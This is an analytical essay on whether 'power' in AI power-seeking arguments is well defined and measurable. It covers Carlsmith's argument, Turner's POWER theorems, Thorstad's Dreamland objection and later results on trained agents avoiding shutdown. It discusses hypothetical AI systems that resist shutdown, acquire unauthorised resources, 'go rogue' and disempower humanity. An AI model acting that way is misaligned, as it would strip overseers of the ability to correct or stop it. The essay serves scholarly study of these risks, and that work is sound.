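# Is "power" in AI power-seeking arguments a well-defined and measurable concept?

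## What "power" means in the informal arguments

In research on AI risk, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps money, computing capacity, influence over people, its own continued operation or anything else that would help it reach a further goal. Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe expect capable systems to behave this way even if nobody asks them to. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the case for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), presents the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the underlying idea in prose in 2008 and 2012, and Alexander Turner and colleagues later turned it into theorems about a quantity they write as POWER. Philosophers have since questioned both the prose arguments and the theorems, and much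 of the dispute is about what "power" means and whether anyone could measure it.

### The argument and the thesis behind it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument one of its leading formulations, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six steps, each conditional on the ones before, with 2070 as the horizon:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at power-conferring work such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over humans would do for those plans.
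2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Developers find it much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power over humans, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
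6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance that all six steps hold at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to above 10 per cent. Five of the six steps involve power or its loss, but "power" may not mean the same thing in each.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's 2012 statement, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this conflates the claim that certain things would help with most goals with the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money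 would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom's thesis has no scale for distinguishing degrees of power-seeking, such as earning a monthly salary and conquering the world.

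Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity is itself useful for a large range of misaligned goals (goals that people did not want the system to have), so a misaligned AI will try to do it. This argument does not need a general notion of power, but only because it takes as a premise the contested claim that disempowering humanity is useful for so many goals.

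Omohundro, and later Bostrom, made the thesis specific with a list. As Carlsmith reports it, the entries are self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists cannot promote its goals; "goal-content integrity", or keeping those goals unchanged, since an agent with different goals would promote something else; better cognition; better technology; and more resources. Each entry has its own justification, and all they visibly share is that they are useful. Survival is a precondition for acting at all, whereas money is something an agent owns and can run out of, and nothing in the list shows why both should count as *power*.

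### Carlsmith's definition

In a footnote, Carlsmith describes power as "something like: the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" to "pursue a wide variety of objectives in a given environment". Later in the report, he says agents would want power because it is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition". He also suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, and wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading term.

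What counts as power depends on the environment. Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. A ramp is a source of power in that environment but in few others, and part of its value there comes from keeping it from the other team.

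Taken literally, though, the definition makes half of instrumental convergence true by stipulation. If power is whatever helps most agents with most objectives, no discovery about AI could show that power doesn't help them. The open questions are which things meet the definition and how much of them is worth having. Steps 4 to 6, however, require "power" to mean control over people, or over resources that people depend on. In that sense, instrumental convergence might be false, so someone has to show that this kind of control would serve most of the goals an AI might have, and would serve them better than the alternatives.

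Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim: a system that plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, also seek power in unintended ways. He grants that exceptions are conceivable. For example, an AI system that runs an electricity grid might, in certain storms, supply only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do serious harm, yet the system doesn't try to gain more computing power or stop humans from removing it. Even a sophisticated planner could behave this way if it never considered plans that involve power, though Carlsmith suspects that training a system to overlook something so useful would be "a delicate dance".

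He gets from useful things to control over humans by observing that, in the actual world, money, energy, infrastructure, computing power, skilled labour and social influence help with a very wide variety of objectives, and that people depend on most of them. An agent that took enough of them would therefore have power over humans. This seems to me a fair way out of the dilemma, but it doesn't specify how much is enough.

 

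<!-- Correction to the sentence just above, which contains a slip: it should read "This is a fair way between the horns of the dilemma, but it leaves 'enough' unexplained." -->

How much power an agent seeks depends on what it must give up to get it, and a definition of power in terms of usefulness leaves this out. In Carlsmith's example, few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

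### Three notions of power

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) divides power into different kinds. One is resource control power, the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions and movements. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, however badly some agent wanted it.

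Goal robust power is the ability to achieve a fixed goal across varying circumstances. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of this power because they could still get there if the bus broke down. A chess player who controls the centre also has it, well before knowing how the game will end.

With goal agnostic power, the goal varies as well. An agent has this kind of power if an observer who does not know the agent's goals would still expect the agent to achieve them. This expectation depends on the observer's own probabilities, so two observers with different beliefs about an agent's likely goals can disagree about how powerful it is without either being mistaken. Carlsmith's definition comes closest to this notion.

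The US presidency shows how the three senses of power differ. Levinstein and Rushing rank the president as the most powerful person in the world in terms of resource control. The office is only somewhat powerful in the goal agnostic sense, since it helps with influencing carbon emissions or culture but gets in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Whether it gives someone goal robust power depends entirely on that person's goals. They note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would actively avoid becoming president.

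Almost any agent with a distant goal has reason to want goal robust power, but what provides it varies. Someone who wants a hundred thousand Twitter followers could become famous first, pay people to follow, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to sign up. The best choice depends on the person's abilities and starting position, so Levinstein and Rushing are agnostic about whether an AI would seek control over resources. They think it more likely if the AI saw humans as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a raw material that humans need too. They personally put the chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent, so they hardly regard the distinction between goal robust power and resource control as a refutation. But the step from sensible preparation to control over humans needs support,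 and an author who uses "power" for both can take that step without giving a reason.

Carlsmith's later writing narrows the claim. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay of his 2025 series, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in behaviour such as resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or acquiring unauthorised resources in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. An AI general that refuses to hand back the army has gone rogue, but one that invades a country on a dictator's orders has not necessarily done so. Carlsmith also does not count it as a "loss of control" when humans voluntarily give power to AI systems, even if it turns out badly.

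In the second essay of the series, Carlsmith still uses a broad notion of power that includes freedom, survival, resources, self-improvement and social influence, among other things. He mostly changes his account of what it takes for an AI to *seek* power. He admits that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and now asks whether going rogue would be the AI's best option overall. He compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she must live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught.

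Time also matters, because an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for computers that would take longer to break into. Most of these considerations stop mattering only when an AI could take over very easily and by many routes, so that even a slight advantage from power might be decisive. This claim is better than the 2021 one because people can examine its parts separately. It is also less general, since people can't use it to make predictions until they have described the AI's options and motives.

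### When has humanity lost power?

Step 5 also needs an account of disempowerment, which a definition of AI power does not provide. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, adopts Carlsmith's definition of AI power and distinguishes three things that could happen to humans. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who directs players with their consent and for their benefit does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales concludes that AI systems could disempower humans in various ways, but that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, for which the case is speculative.

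Ben Garfinkel raised a similar difficulty when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He found it much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he most wanted Carlsmith to clarify the phrase "permanent disempowerment". Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* includes the review and Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel had suggested in 2019 that arguments for existential risk from misaligned AI had shifted over time. Carlsmith saw some drift, but thought the core argument was still that advanced agents would be very powerful and, with problematic objectives, might have default incentives to disempower humans.

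Extinction clearly counts as human disempowerment, and so does imprisonment by an AI government. Garfinkel raised a less clear case, the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human minds dominate the economy. He asked whether humanity would have been disempowered if developers had produced such minds by imitation learning, and he could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations are human, which he tends to accept for literal emulations, and otherwise on how far people intended the transition. He considered a takeover through consensual trade that most humans would have rejected on reflection an edge case. He also described a failure with AI as one that leaves humans with very little "resource-weighted influence over the future" compared with what had been possible. This is the closest the exchange comes to a measure,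 since one could at least try to estimate the share of resources that humans direct, though nobody can observe what would otherwise have been possible.

Garfinkel's other hard case is a benign dictator, an AI that governs well by present standards but will not let anyone remove it. The question is whether humanity is disempowered if the median person keeps as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say no, provided that humans can still direct a great deal of resources as they wish. In Bales's terms, people under such a ruler would not be incapacitated, but they might well be dominated, and they would be disenfranchised to the extent that the ruler alone decided the direction of civilisation.

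Garfinkel was also wary of the word "objectives". A couch potato plans and understands the world well enough to count as a strategically aware planner under Carlsmith's conditions, yet does little beyond errands and video games. Garfinkel argued that the word leads readers to picture something more single-minded, as if the couch potato had thousands of rockets strapped on and stayed still only while they all balanced. Carlsmith answered that couch potatoes do have objectives, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He said the hard part is building something equally harmless that also far outperforms humans at science, strategy and persuasion. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, and that confusion about "pursuing objectives" is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

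Garfinkel still accepts a form of instrumental convergence, in which the best policy for the vast majority of possible objective functions, defined over a sufficiently detailed model of the world, would involve harmful power-granting actions. He doubts Carlsmith's empirical version because a system might pick up an unwanted habit, such as using fire exits, while still rating violence very poorly. His answers implied a 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, and he attributed the difference mainly to step 3.

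Thorstad observes that few versions of the argument discuss the relevant notion of power at length, and wants authors to say which sense they intend and how it supports their conclusion. Garfinkel thinks some fuzziness is inevitable when the systems in question do not yet exist, and neither critic calls the word meaningless.

### The basic terms of decision models

Formal work replaces the loose idea of an objective with a stipulated definition. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between states. For example, a model of a person's free evening could have home, bed, the high street and the cinema as its states. From home, the person can go to bed and stay there, or walk to the high street and then go on to the cinema. If the film sells out one night in ten, trying to get in leads to the cinema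 with probability 0.9 and leaves the person on the high street with probability 0.1.

In these models, a reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. In this example, bed is worth 3 and the cinema 5 for each time step the person spends there, while home and the high street are worth 0. A sleepier person would have a different reward function in the same environment.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One policy is to go straight to bed, and another is to walk into town and see the film. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

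The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 5 two steps away counts as 4.05. If the film never sells out and the evening goes on forever, as it can in these models, bed is worth 3γ/(1 − γ) and the cinema 5γ²/(1 − γ), so the cinema is the better choice when γ is above 0.6. At 0.5, bed is worth 3 and the cinema 2.5. At 0.9, bed is worth 27 and the cinema 40.5. The better choice changes because of the person's patience, since the reward function is the same in both cases.

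In this example, bed is a state that the person never leaves. Thorstad notes that many decision problems represent an AI's shutdown in the same way. The environment does not determine the rewards, so the same map of states can be used with any number of goals. Turner and colleagues' formal definition of power averages over those goals.

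## Turner's formal definition of power and what it proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) treats power much as Carlsmith does, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and introduces a measure of it called POWER. For each state of the environment, POWER measures how well placed an agent would be in that state, averaged over the goals it might have. The theorems below come from the considerably broader version published at NeurIPS in 2021.

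### The definition

The calculation starts with one goal, expressed as a reward function R. The optimal value of a state s, written V*_R(s, γ), is the total discounted reward an agent would collect from s onwards by following an optimal policy. In the free-evening example, the optimal value of home is 40.5 when γ is 0.9 and the cinema is worth 5.

To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues average the optimal value over a probability distribution D of reward functions. The average is E[V*_R(s, γ)], where E is the expected value when R is drawn from D. The agent follows the best policy for each goal.

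This average has two faults. It credits the agent with the reward for the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, so Turner and colleagues subtract R(s). It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by the inverse of that sum removes the growth:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

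POWER is therefore an average reward per future time step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. If the film-goer's goal were the only one in D, home would have a POWER of 4.5 rather than 5, because the walk through the high street uses up a step.

Turner and colleagues work out three cases in which the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In one, an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward for that state, 1/2. In another, an agent can stay where it is, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It can therefore choose the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3.

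Now suppose that the neighbouring state always sends the agent back. Let x be the reward for the agent's own state and y the reward for the neighbour. If x is larger, the agent stays, and its weighted average reward is x. If y is larger, it alternates, and the weighted average of y, x, y, x, … is (y + γx)/(1 + γ). In both cases the average equals (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). The expected value of the larger reward is 2/3 and that of x is 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). That is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and 0.58 as γ nears 1. A very impatient agent gives little weight to what happens after the first move, so the forced return barely matters and its POWER is close to 2/3.

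Patient agents lose POWER mainly through steps they cannot undo. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Power-seeking is therefore always relative to an alternative. For example, staying alive seeks power relative to dying. This definition provides the scale that Bostrom's thesis lacked, but it doesn't specify how much power-seeking would be catastrophic.

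### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

All of these numbers depend on D. If D consists of a single goal that gives shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. A uniform distribution over goals avoids this bias, but developers do not choose their systems' goals at random.

Turner and colleagues avoid committing to one D by comparing counts within orbits. The orbit of a reward function, or of a distribution over reward functions, contains every version that reassigns the same rewards to different states. One state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER as give the second more. Distributions that give both states equal POWER are not counted.

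For example, compare a shutdown state with a state A, where the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0 to these three states. Shutdown has more POWER than A in the two cases where it gets the 3, and A has more in the other four.

The count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice. The count also compares only two states at a time. Most members may rank shutdown below the forced-return state, and most may rank the forced-return state below the free-choice state, but these two majorities need not contain the same members. The theorems therefore don't show that most distributions agree on a ranking of all three states.

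### What the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues compare how many options two states offer by looking at how much discounted time an agent would spend in each state under each policy. They call this a visit distribution, and an agent's options are the visit distributions it can produce. The comparison can ignore options that are never the single best choice for any goal, such as shuttling between two states when the agent could stay in the better one.

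Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. Suppose that the options at one state include a copy of all the useful options at the other, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. Then the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. If it also has a useful option left over, the reverse is false for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the proof, whenever a distribution gives more POWER to the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards produces another member of the orbit that gives more to the state with more options. No two distributions produce the same partner, so the distributions that favor the state with fewer options can't outnumber those that favor the other state.

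Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, where the options after the first include a relabelled copy of the options after the second. The first action, which leaves more options, tends to seek more POWER if the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the second. The first action also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of the two. Both results hold at every discount rate.

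In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who needs groceries and could either ask a friend for a lift or call the friend to end the friendship. After asking for a lift, the person can still do everything they could have done after ending the friendship, and can also ride in the friend's car. Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another. Turner suspected that a weaker conclusion would still hold if the fit were very slightly off, but had not proved it.

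Corollary 6.14 applies more widely, but it assumes an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so only where the agent ends up matters. If it can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of these states is optimal at least as often as staying there. If there is a third such state, the reverse is false.

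The agent may still pass through a state without settling there, as a robot might cross the middle of a room. But it can never leave shutdown, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown entirely.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules but drop the scoring, so a reward function can favour any configuration of the board. If going left gets the player caught by a ghost, that move leads to one final screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the real score.

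However, "most" guarantees only half. Suppose an agent can settle in any of a thousand states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have independent uniform rewards. Shutdown is then best for one goal in a thousand, but the corollary doesn't guarantee a majority that large in every orbit. The paper leaves open whether more symmetries would mean stronger incentives, although Turner told AXRP that a later result gave much larger majorities.

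The tendency to survive also depends on what the final screen shows. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if every game ended with the same "game over" screen, Turner answered that agents maximising average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive.

### When POWER and power come apart

Although POWER measures usefulness, the claim that optimal agents seek it is not true by definition, so it avoids the difficulty with Carlsmith's wording. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three final states, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of them, but sooner. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4, the average for the best of three draws, and going north-east leads to 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because two times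 in three the best final state is one that the agent can reach sooner that way.

In the interview, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. Getting an upgrade that adds the last place would be a waste of time for most destinations. POWER depends on how much the agent gains on average, so a large gain for a few goals can raise it even when another action is better for most goals.

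This matters for the argument about AI because gaining power usually takes time or effort that an agent could spend on its goal. The theorems do apply to a very patient agent at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. It would be odd to say that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues describe an agent at a junction with an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first final state, one leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. For a very patient agent with uniform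 rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the first and second states on the right, so in practice going right gives it a single outcome worth 1/2 on average.

They therefore define suboptimal POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy that the agent knows. At the junction, this is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find three of the five final states, and 5/6 for one that can find all five. An agent can thus gain power by learning, even if it stays in the same state. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "power", but it has two limitations. Calculating it requires knowing what the agent would do if it had each of many other goals, and the propositions above are about optimal POWER instead.

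Neither version measures power over humans. The model has a single agent, and any people are part of its environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Steps 4 to 6 of Carlsmith's argument depend on this link between seeking power and disempowering others. As Thorstad notes, an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

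On the AXRP podcast, Turner described preliminary work on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Two weak chess players can both have the power to win, because each could beat the moves the other will actually make. This surplus of power disappears once both play as well as possible against each other. Turner had no formal result for situations in which everyone can gain, as when someone invents a useful machine and sells it.

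### Dreamland and the division into states

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which every state is one step from every other. The agent can never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options available elsewhere, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it.

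Suppose a very patient agent can settle in shutdown or in any of nine other states, all with independent uniform rewards. Shutdown has a 10% chance of being the best state. If 91 dream states replace shutdown, the chance that the best state is in Dreamland is 91%, even though the nine other states haven't changed.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorems accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to remove the threat. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting argument. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second reply. In the numerical example, Dreamland is again best only one time in ten if all 91 states share a single reward. But then the number of states doesn't show which option is likely to be best unless someone also specifies how the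 agent values them, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on shutdown being one state among many.

Turner had already answered a similar objection, that Pac-Man's death could just as well be "5 googolplex" different states. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that modellers cannot divide the world into states however they like. A trained policy takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and produces an action. The format of those inputs and outputs, together with the rules of the environment, determines the states. The googolplex claim is therefore a false claim about how the system works. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. By the same reasoning, Turner would presumably accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland if it were real and they could tell its states apart.

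In the comments on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one reader objected that its argument only moves the subjectivity to the choice of inputs and outputs. Turner replied that there need not be one correct choice, since a forecaster can consider the designs that developers might use and the goals they might give each one.

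Another commenter, Ofer, imagined adding a log of every past action to the environment. The log affects nothing else, but different histories can no longer lead to the same state. The states form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and if their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, they all have the same POWER. Ofer gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is the whole conversation. Turner agreed that most goals defined over such states favour no particular action, since they can reward any sequence of actions. But the goals people want to give an agent have far more structure, so Turner still expected instrumental convergence in practice.

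This reply defends the definition better than it defends the theorems. If a modeller splits one state into many duplicates and D always gives them equal rewards, every optimal value stays the same, and so does POWER. But the count over an orbit can change, because reassigning rewards among states can give the duplicates different rewards. Turner and colleagues use the count to avoid choosing a distribution over goals, but it works only if someone has already decided which differences between states an agent might care about.

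Even then, we can't predict what an agent will do from what is true of most reward functions in an orbit. Thorstad points out that an agent maximises its own reward function, so the others in the orbit matter only if its designers or its training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning those values to the four acts, but Thorstad's preference for helping isn't a matter of luck. Adding more crimes to the list would lower that fraction without making Thorstad more likely to commit any of them.

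Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but note that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add only that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on training, which the theorems do not model. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the same research. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", saying it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

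## Whether the theorems predict how trained AI systems behave

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to the policies real systems learn. Two papers attempted this, in 2022 and 2023. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals (Goal Realization), that many agents will pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). How much the two papers achieve depends on which of these claims one wants to support.

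A theorem about which actions are optimal for most reward functions is evidence for Goal Realization. Predicting what a trained system will do requires Goal Pursuit, and Carlsmith's argument depends on the catastrophic version of Goal Pursuit.

### Tendencies without optimal agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers any decision procedure that assigns probabilities to outcomes and has adjustable parameters, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

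Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with an apple or with a cherry, and an imperfect agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. It reaches its favourite outcome 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If death is worth 10, the agent dies with probability 0.6. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit lowers this probability to 0.2. Survival is more likely than death under four of the six ways to assign the values, and the count would be the same for an agent that always reached its favourite outcome.

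The theorem doesn't require the agent to have values. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns death into survival, so five of the six settings favour survival. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

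The theorem also gives a minimum size for the majority. If n different rearrangements each turn a preference for A into a preference for B, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. This answers the question about larger majorities that the 2021 paper left open. For example, if an agent settles in whichever of a thousand states it values most, and one of them is shutdown, then at least 999 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour settling in another state as favour shutdown.

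Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure in a series of rooms. They start with the player's first move, for which the prediction depends on what the parameters refer to. Suppose that only one of five moves, climbing down a ladder, keeps the player alive. A procedure retargetable over moves tends to pick one of the other four, and the player dies. A procedure retargetable over later outcomes tends to pick the ladder, because survival makes more of those outcomes reachable.

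They then ask whether the agent leaves the first room. If it aims for the screen it values most among those it could reach after 1,000 steps, it leaves under most ways of valuing the screens, because there are far more screens to see outside. For a learning algorithm, the answer depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never finds its way out of the room, so no change in the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay for a key if the key is worth more than a sword. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword.

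Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this semi-formal analysis that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods they can direct to many tasks. They speculate that advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward) will therefore produce power-seeking policies for most reward settings. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove and needs its own detailed argument.

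"Power" has also become a looser term. Turner and Tadepalli still define a power-seeking policy as one that moves to states with high POWER, but their theorem compares only the sets A and B. They connect these sets to POWER by observing that high-POWER states can generally reach more outcomes. The theorem doesn't even require B to be the larger set. If we reverse the number rule so that the agent survives only on a 1, five of the six settings lead to death, although survival still offers two outcomes and death only one. The size of the set matters when a procedure responds to the values of outcomes, as a useful training method would. The result then shows a tendency towards the larger set of outcomes, and even leaving a room to fetch a sword counts as power-seeking.

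### Permuted values and actual agents

Thorstad accepts that these theorems may support Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for power. However, his objection that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them, also applies here. He calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert".

This holds even for an agent that is unsure about its rewards. The expected reward it calculates for each action already accounts for that uncertainty, so the permutations give it no further reason to act.

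Thorstad also denies that an agent must be lucky to prefer shutting down. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and each of seven other states at 2 or less. Shutdown keeps the highest value in only one in eight rearrangements of these values. Even with imperfect moral learning and training data, the agent could still reliably conclude that shutting down was better than doing grievous harm to people.

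The 2021 model left out training. Turner and Tadepalli include it as a procedure that turns a reward setting into a policy, but they count all the settings in an orbit equally, whereas developers choose one on purpose. A better answer to Thorstad would count only the goals an agent could have acquired in training.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, trainers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Its behaviour was consistent with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching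 the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the agent enters a state where one action is certain to shut it down. During training, it never visited that state or any state it can reach from there. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. No reward is negative.

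Since the agent never visited these states in training, swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 4, and another state gives a reward of 1 at each step the agent stays there. If γ is 0.5, staying is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, counted from arrival. This is less than 4, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 8, so the agent stays.

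The same swap works for every state whose discounted visits can add up to more than one. If there are n such states, the swap turns each goal that favours shutdown into n different goals that favour avoiding it, and no two goals that favour shutdown produce the same one. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine. A more patient agent gives later visits more weight, so more states qualify and the proportion rises.

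Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax them. The ban on negative rewards matters. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −1, another state gives −2 per visit, and discounted visits to that state add up to 3. Shutting down is better, at −1 against −6, and it is still better after the two rewards are swapped, at −2 against −3.

The proof relies most heavily on two other assumptions, that the new states are entirely separate from the training states and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Together, they mean that nothing the agent learned affects how it ranks the new states. In this model, an agent that has learned to help elderly people across every street in one town could just as easily want to rob them in another town.

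CoinRun is evidence that the agent's rewards on new levels were not chosen at random. An agent with random rewards there would have had no particular reason to run to the end of the level. The trained agent did so because it carried over a simple pattern from training, though not the one its trainers wanted.

Krakovna and Kramar answer only part of Thorstad's objection. Unlike the earlier theorems, they exclude goals that conflict with the agent's behaviour in training, and they show why good behaviour in training need not determine how the agent behaves elsewhere. But they still permute values freely wherever training left no direct evidence, and Thorstad argues that a capable learner would have generalised to those cases.

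The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Under these assumptions, it supports Goal Pursuit only for staying switched on, and an agent that avoids shutdown might then do something harmless. Discussing Turner and colleagues, Thorstad similarly argues that resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop a system already trying to disempower them, but is not a reason to expect a system to try.

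### Toy cars and fire exits

In the Open Philanthropy review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel gives examples that bear on whether the number of options affects training at all. He imagines a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off in the first time step. If the engine is on, the car can change its speed in each later step. With three possible speed changes in each of five steps, 243 courses of events are possible, and with a hundred possible changes, ten billion are. If the engine is off, only one is possible. For the vast majority of goals defined over what the car does, the best policy is to start the engine.

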